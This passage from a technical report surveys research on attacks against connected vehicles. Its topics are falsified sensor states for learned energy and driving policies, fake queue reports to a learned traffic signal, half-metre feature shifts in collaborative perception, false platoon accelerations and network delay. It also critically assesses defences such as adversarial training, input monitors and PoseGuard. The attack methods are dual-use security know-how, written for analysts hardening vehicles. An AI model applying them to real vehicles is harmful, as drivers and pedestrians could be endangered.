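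Such checks exist in battery systems, but attackers can try to stay within their tolerances. In *Invisible Manipulation*, Xiao, Song and colleagues (2024) generated false voltage and current readings that stayed within the error margin of a standard bad-data detector but still distorted the software's estimate of the battery's charge. Charge is one of the van's seven inputs, so a server could receive a plausible but false value that the battery's own computer had calculated from false readings.

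The server could check some of the other inputs itself. It has a clock and can store the last L it sent, so it doesn't need to rely on the van for either. Distance and fuel used should never fall during a trip, and a change in position should roughly match the distance driven. FGSM doesn't account for any of these checks. The sign of the change it makes to an input can flip from one message to the next, so with ε = 0.02 the input can swing by 0.04 while the true value stays the same. If an input of 1 represented 60 miles, the reported distance could drop by 2.4 miles while the van waited at a traffic light.

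Wang, Li and colleagues noted that their methods treat each state separately, and expected a trained attacker that exploits the links between successive states to do the same damage with smaller and less frequent changes. Those links also help the defender. Broda-Milian and colleagues tuned an attack until a statistical test could not distinguish the false readings from genuine ones, and the attack still raised electricity use by nearly 10%. But when they applied the test to the changes between successive readings, the false and genuine data differed clearly. That comparison required the true values and used a whole year of data. Individual false readings remained hard to identify because 97.6% of the step-to-step changes fell within the normal range.

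An attacker on the return path can skip these calculations and set L directly. With a very large L, the reference stays at its 60% cap for the entire trip, and the engine runs whenever the charge is below that. With L set to 30 after 30 miles, the reference falls to 10%, and the engine stays off until the battery is almost empty. A false state can move L by only 10 miles per decision, in a direction the attacker does not fully control. Altering the output is therefore easier and more powerful than falsifying the state, unless the van limits the values it accepts.

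An attacker can still benefit from altering the input if they control a sensor or the battery's computer, or if the van authenticates replies but the server accepts unauthenticated states. Altering the input is also harder to investigate than falsifying a reply, because the server's log will show only that the policy responded normally to the data it received. A falsified reply would differ from the one in the log.

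### Altered inputs and altered outputs on a real robot car

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, compared the two approaches on hardware. Their small robot car used one camera to follow a track. A neural network picked the point on the road to aim for, and a simple controller turned that point into a steering command. They ran each attack ten times, with 5 undisturbed seconds followed by 8 seconds of attack in each run. The network ran on the car, so the experiment tests the effects of altered data at each stage of the loop but does not test the mobile link.

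| What the attack altered | Mean steering deviation | Rise in processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.018 | – |
| The network's output | 0.723 | 2.1% |
| The image, with repeated gradient steps | 0.419 | 3,360% |
| The image, replaced by a synthetic road | 0.342 | 9.0% |
| The road itself, with projected lane lines | 0.274 | None |
| The image, with one gradient step (FGSM) | 0.272 | 23.8% |
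| The image, with random noise | 0.196 | 8.4% |

Replacing the output caused the largest average deviation, more than two and a half times that of FGSM. But its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.708 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.226 to 1.220, which includes the averages of most of the image attacks. Ten runs cannot establish that altered outputs always do more harm. The output attack was also far simpler than the image attacks, as it overwrote a pair of coordinates, needed no knowledge of the network and took almost no computing power.

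The repeated-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), recalculates the gradient after each small step and keeps the total change within the limit. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on the car's own computer, where it cut the frame rate by 68.5%. Slow updates may therefore have caused some of the steering deviation, and an attacker using a separate computer would not have caused that slowdown. The limit also allowed sizeable image changes, since 1 in the network's normalised units equals about 57 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image. The same gradient methods apply to images that a car streams to a server for object detection.

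Nguyen and colleagues measured steering commands but not lane departures or collisions, and the car had no defences against the attacks. The experiment supports prioritising output protection over defences against subtle image attacks, mainly because altering outputs takes little skill.

### A traffic signal that believes its reports

Altering inputs can be just as simple. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, October 2026) describes an attack on a learned traffic signal that relies on reports from connected vehicles. Although the signal does not control a vehicle, it resembles the van's policy in that it acts on a short list of numbers that arrive over a radio link and has no sensor of its own to check them.

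The simulation reproduced a real junction in Cologne. Every 10 seconds, the policy received the queue length and the longest wait in each of eight lanes, then chose one of eight signal settings. The attacker could only add fake vehicles to the queues reported from one of the four approaches. Without an attack, vehicles waited 5.3 seconds on average. With up to ten fake vehicles per lane, the average rose to 15.4 seconds, and with up to 20 it rose to 27.2 seconds.

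To calculate these reports, the attacker had trained an imitation of the policy by watching its own approach and the signal settings. The imitation turned out to be unnecessary. At ten vehicles per lane, Saleh and colleagues compared attackers with very different knowledge:

| Attacker | Average wait |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 s |
| Adds a random number of fake vehicles | 9.8 s |
| Uses the imitation's gradients | 15.4 s |
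| Uses the real policy's gradients | 17.0 s |
| Always reports the largest queue allowed | 17.5 s |
| Uses the real gradients and may alter every input, up or down | 56.4 s |

The last attacker is a theoretical upper bound, since nobody on one approach could erase real vehicles or edit the reports from the other roads. Among attackers who could only add vehicles to their own queue, knowing the policy made almost no difference, because they all wanted to raise the same numbers and a fixed rule does that as well as following a gradient.

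The attack also delayed drivers on the other approaches. At ten vehicles per lane, the wait on the attacker's approach dropped from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds, while the wait on the other three rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds. The signal gave more green time to the road with the false queue.

Even with 20 fake vehicles per lane, the learned signal produced shorter waits than a fixed-time signal at the same junction, which averaged 38.9 seconds. The policy in the main tests was also among the more vulnerable ones. Across five separately trained policies, ten fake vehicles raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. Because one authenticated car could not appear as ten, the attacker would need either several false identities or control of a device that reports for the whole approach.

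Analysts should test a remote vehicle policy against crude attacks before sophisticated ones. Wang, Li and colleagues didn't try reporting a nearly empty battery in every message, but that might well have made the policy raise L and burn fuel. An analyst can run such a test in minutes by holding each input at its lowest and highest accepted values for a whole trip. If that causes unacceptable harm, a gradient-based calculation adds little to the case for fixing the problem.

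### Training the policy on false states

Wang, Li and colleagues suggested two defences against their attacks, adversarial training and input monitoring, but tested neither. Adversarial training exposes the policy to false states while it is still learning. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a 2017 method for deep Q-networks, which learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experiences. The training software periodically adds false states to this buffer, chosen to make the network's predictions as wrong as possible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that disturbances build up over a trip, so a training attack that is too strong makes the task impossible to learn, while one that is too weak teaches little.

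In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Fan, Wei and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to turn left across oncoming traffic while a second learned policy falsified its inputs over several steps to cause a crash. When the changes were limited to ε = 0.05, an ordinary policy crashed in 99% of attacked runs, an earlier adversarially trained policy in 31.8%, and the new policy in 12.8%. But the new policy crashed in 25.5% of runs when the limit was only 0.03. A larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does, so a perfect attacker would cause at least as many crashes at 0.05 as at 0.03. Unless the policy was different in the two tests, the attacker at 0.05 missed better attacks, and 12.8% understates the worst case.

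In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an overlapping team then trained a policy against an attacker that acts only at a few critical moments. With ε = 0.03, the policy crashed in 3.7% of attacked runs, against 31.8% to 82.2% for the alternatives. With ε = 0.07, its crash rate was 38.7%. Without an attack, it drove about 15% more slowly than the fastest alternative (10.98 against 12.97 metres per second), and some of its safety may come from that caution. The earlier adversarially trained method crashed in 51.8% of runs against the new attacker, but it had also crashed in 18.3% of runs without any attack, so the change of attacker does not explain all of those crashes.

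Work outside driving gives similar reasons for caution. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that leading robust policies for video games still failed when inputs were altered in directions not covered in training. For Broda-Milian and colleagues' battery controller, adversarial training reduced the damage from every attack but increased electricity use in normal operation, which cancelled the benefit for total consumption. Restricting the controller to a fixed set of actions helped with less effect on normal operation, where it performed nearly the same as the best continuous controller. An attack that was hard to detect added about 10 percentage points to consumption with continuous actions and 2.5 points with discrete ones. The van's five permitted changes to L are a restriction of this kind.

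Adversarial training is therefore worth considering where inputs are hard to authenticate and a mistake could cause a crash. It is a weaker choice for an energy policy, where it would increase fuel use on every ordinary trip. It does not protect against someone who alters the policy's output.

### Monitoring the inputs

A monitor inspects each state before it reaches the policy and corrects or rejects any that look wrong. The policy needs no retraining, but a badly chosen monitor can do more harm than an attack. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence on a simulated moon lander and a simulated highway. Gradient attacks with ε up to 0.05 left one highway policy's performance at about 100% of normal. With a detector that replaced suspicious inputs with the last input it had accepted, performance fell to between 15% and 17%. Averaging the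 last three inputs, a gentler defence, reduced performance to about 54%. On the moon lander, the same averaging raised one policy's score under attack from 59% to 75% of normal.

The highway results are weak evidence that a policy can withstand attacks. Another highway policy scored exactly 100% under every attack and every defence, which may mean only that its actions hardly depended on its inputs. The attacks also tried to change the policy's actions without planning ahead to cause a crash. In Fan and colleagues' tests, one ordinary policy barely reacted to single-step gradient attacks (FGSM) but crashed in 76.5% of runs when the attacker planned ahead. An analyst who tests only with FGSM could easily approve such a policy.

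Monitors based on physical limits seem more promising for a vehicle than purely statistical ones, because a moving car follows known laws and a false alarm has consequences. For the traffic signal, Saleh and colleagues suggest checking how fast a queue can grow and whether reports from different approaches are consistent. The equivalent checks for the van would be that the distance never falls and that the charge level drops at a believable rate per mile. Neither check has test results yet. Both leave room for a patient attacker, who could report a charge level that drifts slowly away from the truth.

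Any test of a monitor should include an attacker who knows how it works. *ARB4WM* (2026) notes that apparent robustness can depend strongly on how it is evaluated. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated false camera images that fitted the preceding ones, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. This lowered a simulated driving policy's score from 40.3 to 22.8 or less with every defence they tried. In one version, the policy received only false images, which together showed a consistent journey. Comparing each image with the previous ones could not expose this attack, but a single true image from another source could.

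## Test what false messages from other vehicles can cause

If a vehicle acts on data from other vehicles, an attacker with one genuine car can mislead it by sending false data. An analyst has to find out what that data can make the receiving car do, and how often the car's defences would catch it without raising constant false alarms.

### What a valid certificate proves

V2V messages normally carry a digital signature, and a certificate links the signing key to an approved participant. A valid signature proves who sent the message and that nobody altered it, but not that its content is true. Signatures therefore keep out outsiders but not insiders with valid keys, as van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues (2016) point out in a survey of ways to detect false data.

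Engineers call sending incorrect data "misbehaviour". 5GAA, an association of carmakers and telecoms companies, defines it to include both wilful and inadvertent cases in its *White Paper on Misbehaviour Detection* (2022). Vehicles look for misbehaviour locally and may report it to a central Misbehaviour Authority. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) lists software updates and control over the sender's certificates among the possible remedies. ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, specifies the reporting service in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026). Reporting can eventually remove a car that sends false data from the network, but too late to help a vehicle that must decide now whether to brake.

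Local detection starts with simple checks, such as whether a car's reported position is consistent with its reported speed. ETSI (2023) lists interoperability tests for detectors of false position, speed and acceleration. A car that reports a steady 20 metres per second, for example, should move 2 metres between messages sent 0.1 seconds apart. If its reported position jumps by 10 metres, it contradicts the reported speed. This check exposes careless falsification, but an attacker who sends consistent positions and speeds will pass it.

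### How false data enter a shared picture

Collaborative perception merges much richer data than a position and a speed, and the attacker's task depends on what the vehicles share.

In early fusion, vehicles share raw data, which uses a lot of bandwidth and requires an attacker to invent points that a real lidar could have recorded. Late fusion is very easy to attack because vehicles share detected objects instead, so an attacker can send a shifted box that overrides the correct one when the receiver merges overlapping detections.

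Intermediate fusion is the most common design in research. Each vehicle's neural network turns its sensor data into a feature map, a grid laid over the road with a list of numbers for every cell. The receiver merges the maps and runs a detector on the result. An attacker has to find numbers that still produce the desired false object after the receiver merges them with genuine feature maps from other vehicles.

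The same notation covers all three designs:

y = g(f(V), f(A), f(X))

V, A and X are the sensor data of the victim, the attacker and the other vehicles. The function f turns sensor data into whatever the vehicles share, g merges the contributions and detects objects, and y is the resulting list of objects. The attacker adds a falsification δ to its own contribution:

y′ = g(f(V), f(A) + δ, f(X))

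Only the attacker's own term changes, so encrypting and signing all the traffic leaves y′ exactly as it was.

### Half a metre per frame

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, May 2026) reports the most complete test of how such a falsification affects driving. Earlier attacks mostly made cars appear or disappear, which detectors can notice. This attack shifts the apparent position of a real car already in view by at most 0.5 metres per frame (one round of sensing and sharing). In a "move-in" attack, a car in the next lane seems to drift towards the victim's lane, so the victim brakes unnecessarily. In a "move-out" attack, a car that is in the victim's way seems to be clear of the lane, so the victim brakes late or not at all.

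The attacker controls one participating vehicle and knows the internal weights of the shared perception model. Assuming this knowledge is reasonable where all the cars run the same model, because the attacker can inspect their own copy. The attacker does not know how the victim tracks objects, predicts their movement or plans its path, and cannot see other vehicles' data for the current frame. The falsified features must also be ready before the next merge. Zhang and colleagues needed about 36 milliseconds per frame to produce them on a server with a powerful graphics processor, less than the 50 to 100 milliseconds a complete frame takes.

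To make a car appear in a false position, the attacker calculates what a lidar would have recorded if the car had stood there, and amplifies the resulting features so that they outweigh those from honest vehicles. A small neural network then makes corrections. The researchers first tested the attack on single frames, with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres. An attack counted as successful if the detected box and the intended false box shared more than half of their combined area. It succeeded in 75% to 94% of cases in OPV2V, a simulated dataset, and in 76% in V2X-Real, a dataset recorded with real vehicles.

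A half-metre shift in a car's apparent position leaves it in its own lane, but the tracker and prediction model can turn such shifts into much larger errors. The tracker links detections from successive frames to estimate how each object is moving, and the prediction model extends that movement, here by two seconds. Suppose a car drives straight ahead but appears 0, 0.25 and 0.5 metres closer to the victim's lane in three frames taken 0.1 seconds apart. It would appear to be moving sideways at 2.5 metres per second, which would put it 5 metres further over in two seconds. Real trackers smooth out some of this movement. In the experiments, shifts of 0.5 metres per frame led to about 1.4 metres of accumulated tracking error, which the prediction model turned into typical errors of 3 to 5 metres.

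Zhang and colleagues first measured the consequences of false messages by replaying recorded traffic, so the victim could not react. The attacker falsified three frames, and a case counted as dangerous if the other car's predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim. This happened in 19% to 50% of the 102 simulated scenes, depending on the perception model and on what the attacker knew about the prediction model. The 50% came from a test in which the victim used a different prediction model from the one the attacker had prepared for, so keeping that model secret would do little to protect the victim. In the 45 real-world scenes, only 7% to 11% of cases were dangerous.

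In the second set of tests, the victim vehicle drove in the CARLA simulator using its own perception, tracking, prediction and cruise control while the attacker falsified data live. Move-in attacks caused unwarranted braking in 9 of 12 scenarios (75%), and the victim lost 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. Move-out attacks delayed braking and raised the risk of collision in 4 of 10 scenarios (40%). Some of these attacks ended in collisions at 12 to 14 km/h.

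With so few runs, the percentages are rough. The 95% confidence intervals are about 43% to 95% for the first and 12% to 74% for the second. The victim also shared data only with the attacker, so there was no correct data from a third car to contradict the false features. Speeds were low, around 22 km/h in the cases described, and nobody has tried the attack on real moving cars. Still, the closed-loop tests show that the error can affect the victim's braking.

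Some attacks failed because the tracker smoothed out almost all of the shift. Another failed because the false cut-in stayed far enough ahead that the planner did not respond to it. Smoothing and generous safety margins therefore gave some protection without detecting the attack.

### What a 5% false-positive rate would mean on the road

Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of clean cases, then counted how many attacks it caught in the replayed traffic scenes. No existing detector caught more than 13.1% of attacks in any setting. Two of them, LUCIA and MADE, caught between 4.4% and 8.5%, hardly better than flagging at random. Both examine the whole feature map, and the attack changes less than 0.3% of it.

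Their own detector, PoseGuard, checks individual objects that could affect the car's planned path. It compares the shared detection of each object with what the car's own sensors show, and drops the objects for which the two match. For the rest, it compares the vehicles' features in the small area around the object. PoseGuard caught 58% to 84% of the attacks on simulated scenes and 49% to 53% on real-world ones. In the closed-loop simulation, it flagged all 22 runs.

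A 5% false-positive rate sounds modest. But if a car made one such check on every frame at 10 frames per second, the total would be:

0.05 × 10 × 3,600 = 1,800 false alarms an hour

That is one false alarm every two seconds. This figure can't predict how often PoseGuard would raise false alarms on the road, because each test in the paper checks a single object in a scene selected for the purpose, rather than a frame of ordinary driving. The comparison also skipped the first two steps and treated the object as already selected. The complete system might have nothing to check for minutes on a quiet road and several objects to check per frame in dense traffic. If one object reached the final check in every hundred frames, a 5% rate would give 18 false alarms an hour. With three objects in every frame, it would give 5,400. The rate could also exceed 5% in practice, since the objects that reach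 the final check are those on which the sensors already disagree.

More short test cases would not help much. Even a detector with no false alarms in 300 clean cases could, at 95% confidence, have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1%, or 360 false alarms an hour at one check per frame. An analyst should ask for the number of alarms per hour over many hours of ordinary driving without an attack.

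Waiting for several alarms in a row before responding would reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent, requiring three in a row would cut them from 1,800 an hour to about 4.5. Whatever confuses the detector in one frame is probably still there in the next, so the actual reduction would be smaller. The rule would also delay the response to a real attack, and the replayed attacks lasted only three frames. The attacker in the closed-loop tests falsified only every other frame, which would defeat a rule that needs consecutive alarms.

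The acceptable number of alarms depends on what the car does in response. Braking at every alarm would be intolerable. Ignoring data from neighbouring vehicles about one object does little harm if the car can see that object itself, as it generally could in these tests. It does much more harm if the object is a pedestrian hidden behind a truck.

PoseGuard's detection rate also depends on the attacker not adapting to it, because it mainly detects the amplification of the false features. Without amplification, its detection rate in the single-frame tests fell to between 9% and 15%. The attack still succeeded in 42% to 68% of those cases, compared with 75% to 94% with amplification. An attacker who knew about PoseGuard could skip amplification, accept the lower success rate, and usually go undetected. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and do not present their detector as a complete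 defense.

### What each defence takes for granted

Every defence for collaborative perception needs something to compare a suspicious contribution with, and fails when that reference is itself wrong or too coarse.

| Defence | What the receiver compares | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus (ROBOSAC) | Its own detections with those from random groups of neighbours | Its own sensors are honest, and it soon finds a group without attackers |
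| Occupied space (CAD) | Areas that different vehicles report as free or occupied | The falsification creates a large enough conflict |
| Feature distance (LUCIA) | Each vehicle's feature map with all the others | Attackers are few and their maps stand out |
| Trust over time (MATE) | The consistency of each vehicle's detections over many frames | False detections keep contradicting other vehicles |
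| Combined trust scores (GLST) | Whole maps, critical areas and overall structure | Its own sensors are honest |
| Successive frames (PRBI) | The current shared picture with the last accepted one | The first frame is correct, one vehicle is honest, and an attack changes much of the picture |

The effectiveness of some defences depends heavily on the number of attackers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, compared three defences against Pretend Benign, an attack that concentrates on areas where the receiving car is unsure and mostly leaves clearly visible objects alone. The vehicles in this test saved bandwidth by sending only the parts of their maps that seemed most useful, which favours false features in those uncertain areas. The scores below are average precision, which reflects both missed and false detections. Without an attack, the system scored 0.91.

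| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Consensus (ROBOSAC) | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Feature distance (LUCIA) | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Combined trust scores (GLST) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but nearly useless against two. It assigns less trust to vehicles whose features differ from everyone else's, but two attackers' features resemble each other, which makes both look more normal. This happened even though the attackers in this test did not coordinate. GLST adds up three scores, weighted 0.3 for similarity of the whole map, 0.5 for critical areas and 0.2 for structure, so an attacker who satisfies one comparison can still fail another. ROBOSAC's low score against a single attacker is odd, which suggests some caution about individual figures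 in the table. Anyone who relies on a defence tested against one attacker should at least repeat the test with two.

Most of these designs assume that the receiving car's own sensor data is reliable. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption because an attacker could also deceive the car's own lidar, for instance with a laser. Its method, PRBI, compares the objects in the current frame with those in the last accepted frame. It calculates their similarity by dividing the number of matched objects by the number of distinct objects in the two frames together. This similarity was around 0.8 in normal driving and rarely above 0.3 under attack.

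If similarity falls below 0.35, PRBI splits the vehicles into two groups, builds a separate picture from each, and compares both pictures with the last accepted frame. It counts how often each vehicle was in a group that passed. A group containing an attacker should never pass, so PRBI treats vehicles whose count stays at zero as suspects. The share of checks that pass also gives an estimate of the number of attackers, about one if half pass and two if a quarter do.

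With two attackers among five vehicles, a strong gradient attack cut one perception model's average precision from 80.7 to 17.0 (on a scale of 100), and PRBI brought it back to 68.9. A car using only its own sensors scored 56.4, so sharing with the defence was better than not sharing. Any such test should include this comparison, because a defence that scores below the single car has no practical use. PRBI identified every attacker in the reported tests with five vehicles and needed about 2.5 extra checks per frame, against roughly 7 for two earlier methods. It was slower in larger groups, taking up to 500 frames to settle with 20 vehicles, or 50 seconds at 10 frames per second.

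The similarity measure is PRBI's weak point. If ten cars are in view and an attacker invents one more, ten of eleven objects still match and the similarity is 0.91. Removing one real car leaves it at 0.9, and a car shifted by half a metre would probably still count as a match. None of these changes would bring the similarity close to 0.35. Yu and colleagues argue that an attack that leaves similarity high has not significantly affected perception, but Zhang and colleagues caused braking and collisions with changes this small. PRBI therefore looks useful against attacks that corrupt most of the perceived scene, but much less useful against one well-placed false object.

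*Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes an attacker who chooses when and where to insert a false object by storing earlier feature maps from all the vehicles and working out which areas several of them can see. The false object persists over consecutive frames, so checking only for objects that flicker in and out would not expose it.

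### Learned misbehaviour detectors have blind spots of their own

Detectors of false status messages increasingly use trained models instead of fixed rules, so attackers can target the detector as well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, Sedar and Kalalas (2026) trained a detector that reads a series of messages and labels the sender genuine or misbehaving. They compared it with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Both detected cars that reported random speeds almost perfectly, as long as the data were complete.

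Real V2X data have gaps because radio messages get lost and sensors fail. In the first attack, the attacker filled these gaps with values calculated from the averages and normal spread of genuine traffic, which required no knowledge of the model's weights. The reinforcement-learning detector missed 58% to 78% of these attempts, depending on how many values were missing and in what pattern. XGBoost missed at most 35%, and under 0.4% for one pattern of gaps.

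The learned detector's overall accuracy still stayed between 88% and 93% during the attack, because accuracy also counts the messages it classified correctly. A test report that gave only accuracy would not have shown the problem, so analysts should also ask for the share of attacks missed.

XGBoost did worse in a second attack, in which the attacker replaced values in complete data with unusually low ones. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, dropped abruptly from 0.98 to 0.83, while the learned detector's declined gradually from 1.00 to 0.93. The learned detector also recognised most kinds of misbehaviour better in ordinary driving with gaps in the data but no attack on the detector. Running both and investigating where they disagree might detect more than either alone, though Sedar and Kalalas did not test this. Both attacks involved only the random-speed case.

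### False acceleration in a platoon

Vehicles in a platoon drive close behind one another, and each receives the speed and acceleration of the car ahead by radio. This lets a follower respond before its radar has measured a change in the gap. It also means that a single false acceleration value can cause harm, because the value directly influences the follower's motor.

Vyas and Dey (2025), in *Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles Under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks*, simulated this for a battery-powered platoon in an October study. The following car uses a conventional, hand-written control law:

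requested acceleration = 0.7 × e + 1.0 × (rate of change of e) + a

Here a is the acceleration that the car ahead reports, and e is the actual gap minus the desired gap. The desired gap is 5 metres plus the distance the car travels in 0.6 seconds at its current speed. The attacker added 10 metres per second squared to a, and also made the battery's current sensor read 2 amperes too low, so the battery delivered more power than the controller requested.

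These settings allow a rough estimate of the effect. If the car ahead holds a steady speed, the follower stops closing in only when its requested acceleration is zero. With a false value of 10 in the last term, this happens when e is −14.3 metres, so at 72 km/h the gap would shrink from the desired 17 metres to 2.7. Below about 56 km/h, the cars would collide. The false current adds comparatively little, equivalent to another 0.8 metres per second squared at a cell voltage of about 4 volts.

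The defender was a policy, trained with reinforcement learning, that added a correction to the requested acceleration. It received the gap error and a residual, the difference between the car's measured motion and the motion a model predicted without the attack. In training it earned 10 points whenever the gap was within a metre of the desired value and lost 1,000 otherwise. The follower came closer than the 5-metre minimum without the defender, but the gap stayed close to normal when the defender was active. Vyas and Dey then strengthened each attack and found that the defender coped with up to 15 metres per second squared of false acceleration, or up to 40 amperes of false current. Beyond that, its largest permitted correction, 10 metres per second squared, was not enough.

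The result is less reassuring than the attack sizes suggest. No ordinary car accelerates at 10 metres per second squared, about the acceleration of free fall, so a simple limit on accepted values would have stopped this attack without any learning. A limit of 3, for example, would reduce the final gap error from 14.3 metres to 4.3. The defender also depends on a model of the car ahead that supplies that car's true speed and acceleration, unaffected by any attack. A real follower has no such model of another driver's decisions, so it would have to estimate the speed and acceleration from its own radar, with errors and some delay. The study does not test the defender under those conditions.

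Trained defenders may also fail against attacks unlike those they were trained on. Wang, Li and Shi (2025) raised this concern in *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* about another group's 2023 controller, which had learned to resist one particular attacker. The controller's performance against attacks with a different frequency, size or pattern was unknown, and real defenders rarely know the attacker's method. They were discussing false commands to the steering and motor, but the concern also applies to false messages from other vehicles. Vyas and Dey trained on many combinations of attack sizes, which helps, but the tests they report use constant offsets that begin at the start of the run. A slow drift, an oscillation or a false speed could produce a different result. Wang, Li and Shi also trained an attacker to avoid detection, and a standard residual-based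 detector recognised only 7% to 15% of its attack steps. A defender that waits for a large residual could be just as slow to respond.

One alternative is to estimate the falsification and subtract it. *Resilient Control of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) takes this approach without a learned policy and tests it with false data on all seven links of a platoon at once. The attacker derives false position, speed and acceleration from one invented movement, so the three values are consistent. In one test, the false acceleration is only 0.05 metres per second squared once the attack has settled, too small for any limit on acceleration to catch. The error that remains after correction depends on how fast the falsification changes, not on its size. Such a method should therefore handle a large, steady falsification better than a small one that changes quickly,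 whereas a simple limit mainly catches large ones.

A platoon test should therefore include constant, slowly drifting and rapidly changing falsifications, some of them consistent across all three values. It should also include a run in which the follower ignores the radio and keeps a longer gap using its own radar. If the defended platoon is no safer than in that run, the radio link shortens the gaps but adds a risk.

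## Plan for delay, packet loss and loss of the cloud

An attacker who cannot forge a message may still be able to delay it, and neither encryption nor signatures prevent this. A controller that treats the late data as current then responds to a situation that has passed. Causing delay also requires less access than most forgeries, since the attacker may need only to send enough traffic to fill a queue that the vehicle's messages pass through.

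### How far a car travels on old data

While a message is on its way, the car keeps moving:

distance = speed × delay

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second, so it travels 3.5 metres during a delay of 250 milliseconds and 28 metres during a delay of 2 seconds.

| Delay | 30 km/h | 50 km/h | 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.8 m | 1.4 m | 3.3 m |
| 250 ms | 2.1 m | 3.5 m | 8.3 m |
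| 1 s | 8.3 m | 13.9 m | 33.3 m |
| 2 s | 16.7 m | 27.8 m | 66.7 m |

These distances apply to fixed objects such as stop signs and parked cars. With another moving car, the error depends on what that car does during the delay. Suppose the car ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared just after sending a message that reports a steady speed. After t seconds, it is 4t² metres short of where it would have been at that speed, so doubling the delay can roughly quadruple the error. The error is 0.25 metres after 250 milliseconds, 4 metres after one second and, if the car was travelling at 50 km/h, almost 16 metres after two.

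A controller can partly compensate for a constant, known delay. Jitter, which is variation in the delay, is harder to handle because messages arrive in bunches with gaps between them.

Packet loss often causes delay. Networks split large messages into packets, and the common transport protocol TCP resends any that go missing, holding back later data until they arrive. Large messages are the most affected because they need more packets. If a camera image takes 30 packets and the network loses 0.5% of packets at random, about 14% of images will lack at least one packet on the first attempt, rising to 79% at 5% loss. The seven numbers that the delivery van sends to its remote policy would fit into a single packet, so at 0.5% loss the van would lose only one message in 200.

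### A robot car driven from a server

Al Islam and El-Wakeel, at West Virginia University, tested altered images and a degraded connection on their small robot car. The car took commands from a workstation that stood in for the cloud server, and it had no onboard logic to check them. The workstation detected objects with a small version of YOLOv8, a widely used neural network, which the researchers had trained on images from the car.

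In the image attack, the assumed attacker was inside the server, knew the detector's weights and could alter each image just before detection. On unaltered test images, the detector had a precision of 0.73, meaning 73% of the objects it reported were correct, and a recall of 0.68, meaning it found 68% of the objects present. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single gradient step (FGSM) lowered precision to 0.38 and recall to 0.46. Ten smaller steps (PGD) lowered precision to 0.22 and recall to 0.15. Even at half that pixel limit, PGD caused the detector to mistake many stop signs and traffic lights for vehicles or background.

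An attacker with this much access could overwrite the driving commands instead, so the figures are mainly useful for measuring how fragile the detector is. They also come from stored images. Al Islam and El-Wakeel conclude that altered images and a poor connection worsen each other's effects, but they report no driving run that combined the two.

They tested the connection on a moving car, on a track with three stop signs and a traffic light. In each condition they added either a delay or random packet loss:

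| Condition | Stop sign 1 | Stop sign 2 | Stop sign 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| 100 ms delay | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| 150 ms delay | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 250 ms delay | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 0.5% loss | Stopped | Stopped | Missed |
| 2% loss | Stopped | Missed | Missed |
| 5% loss | Stopped | Missed | Missed |

Steering got worse too. The car strayed slightly at corners with 100 milliseconds of delay and swung from side to side with 150 milliseconds or 2% packet loss. With 250 milliseconds or 5% loss, it left its lane and failed to complete laps.

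The paper's text describes two of these conditions more mildly than its table does. The text says the car stopped at all three signs with 0.5% loss, but the table records a miss at the third. The text also says that violations "begin to appear" at 150 milliseconds, but the table shows three misses out of three. The table gives only one outcome per sign and the paper mentions no repeated runs, so it would be unwise to infer a threshold between 100 and 150 milliseconds.

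A toy vehicle supports only limited conclusions about real cars. If the robot was moving at 0.3 metres per second, a delay of 150 milliseconds carried it less than 5 centimetres, compared with 2.1 metres for a car at 50 km/h. Whether a delay causes a missed stop also depends on how the controller is tuned and when it commands braking, so the longer distance alone does not show that a real car would do far worse. A real car would probably also have emergency braking and some perception of its own, which the robot lacked. The robot and its workstation shared a private local network, whereas a mobile network adds varying delays even without an attack.

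A control loop that works on a good connection can fail after a delay that people on a video call would barely notice, even though every image and command is genuine. Other vehicles can fail in the same way, but the 150-millisecond figure is a poor guide to how much delay they can tolerate.

### A real car behind a simulated one

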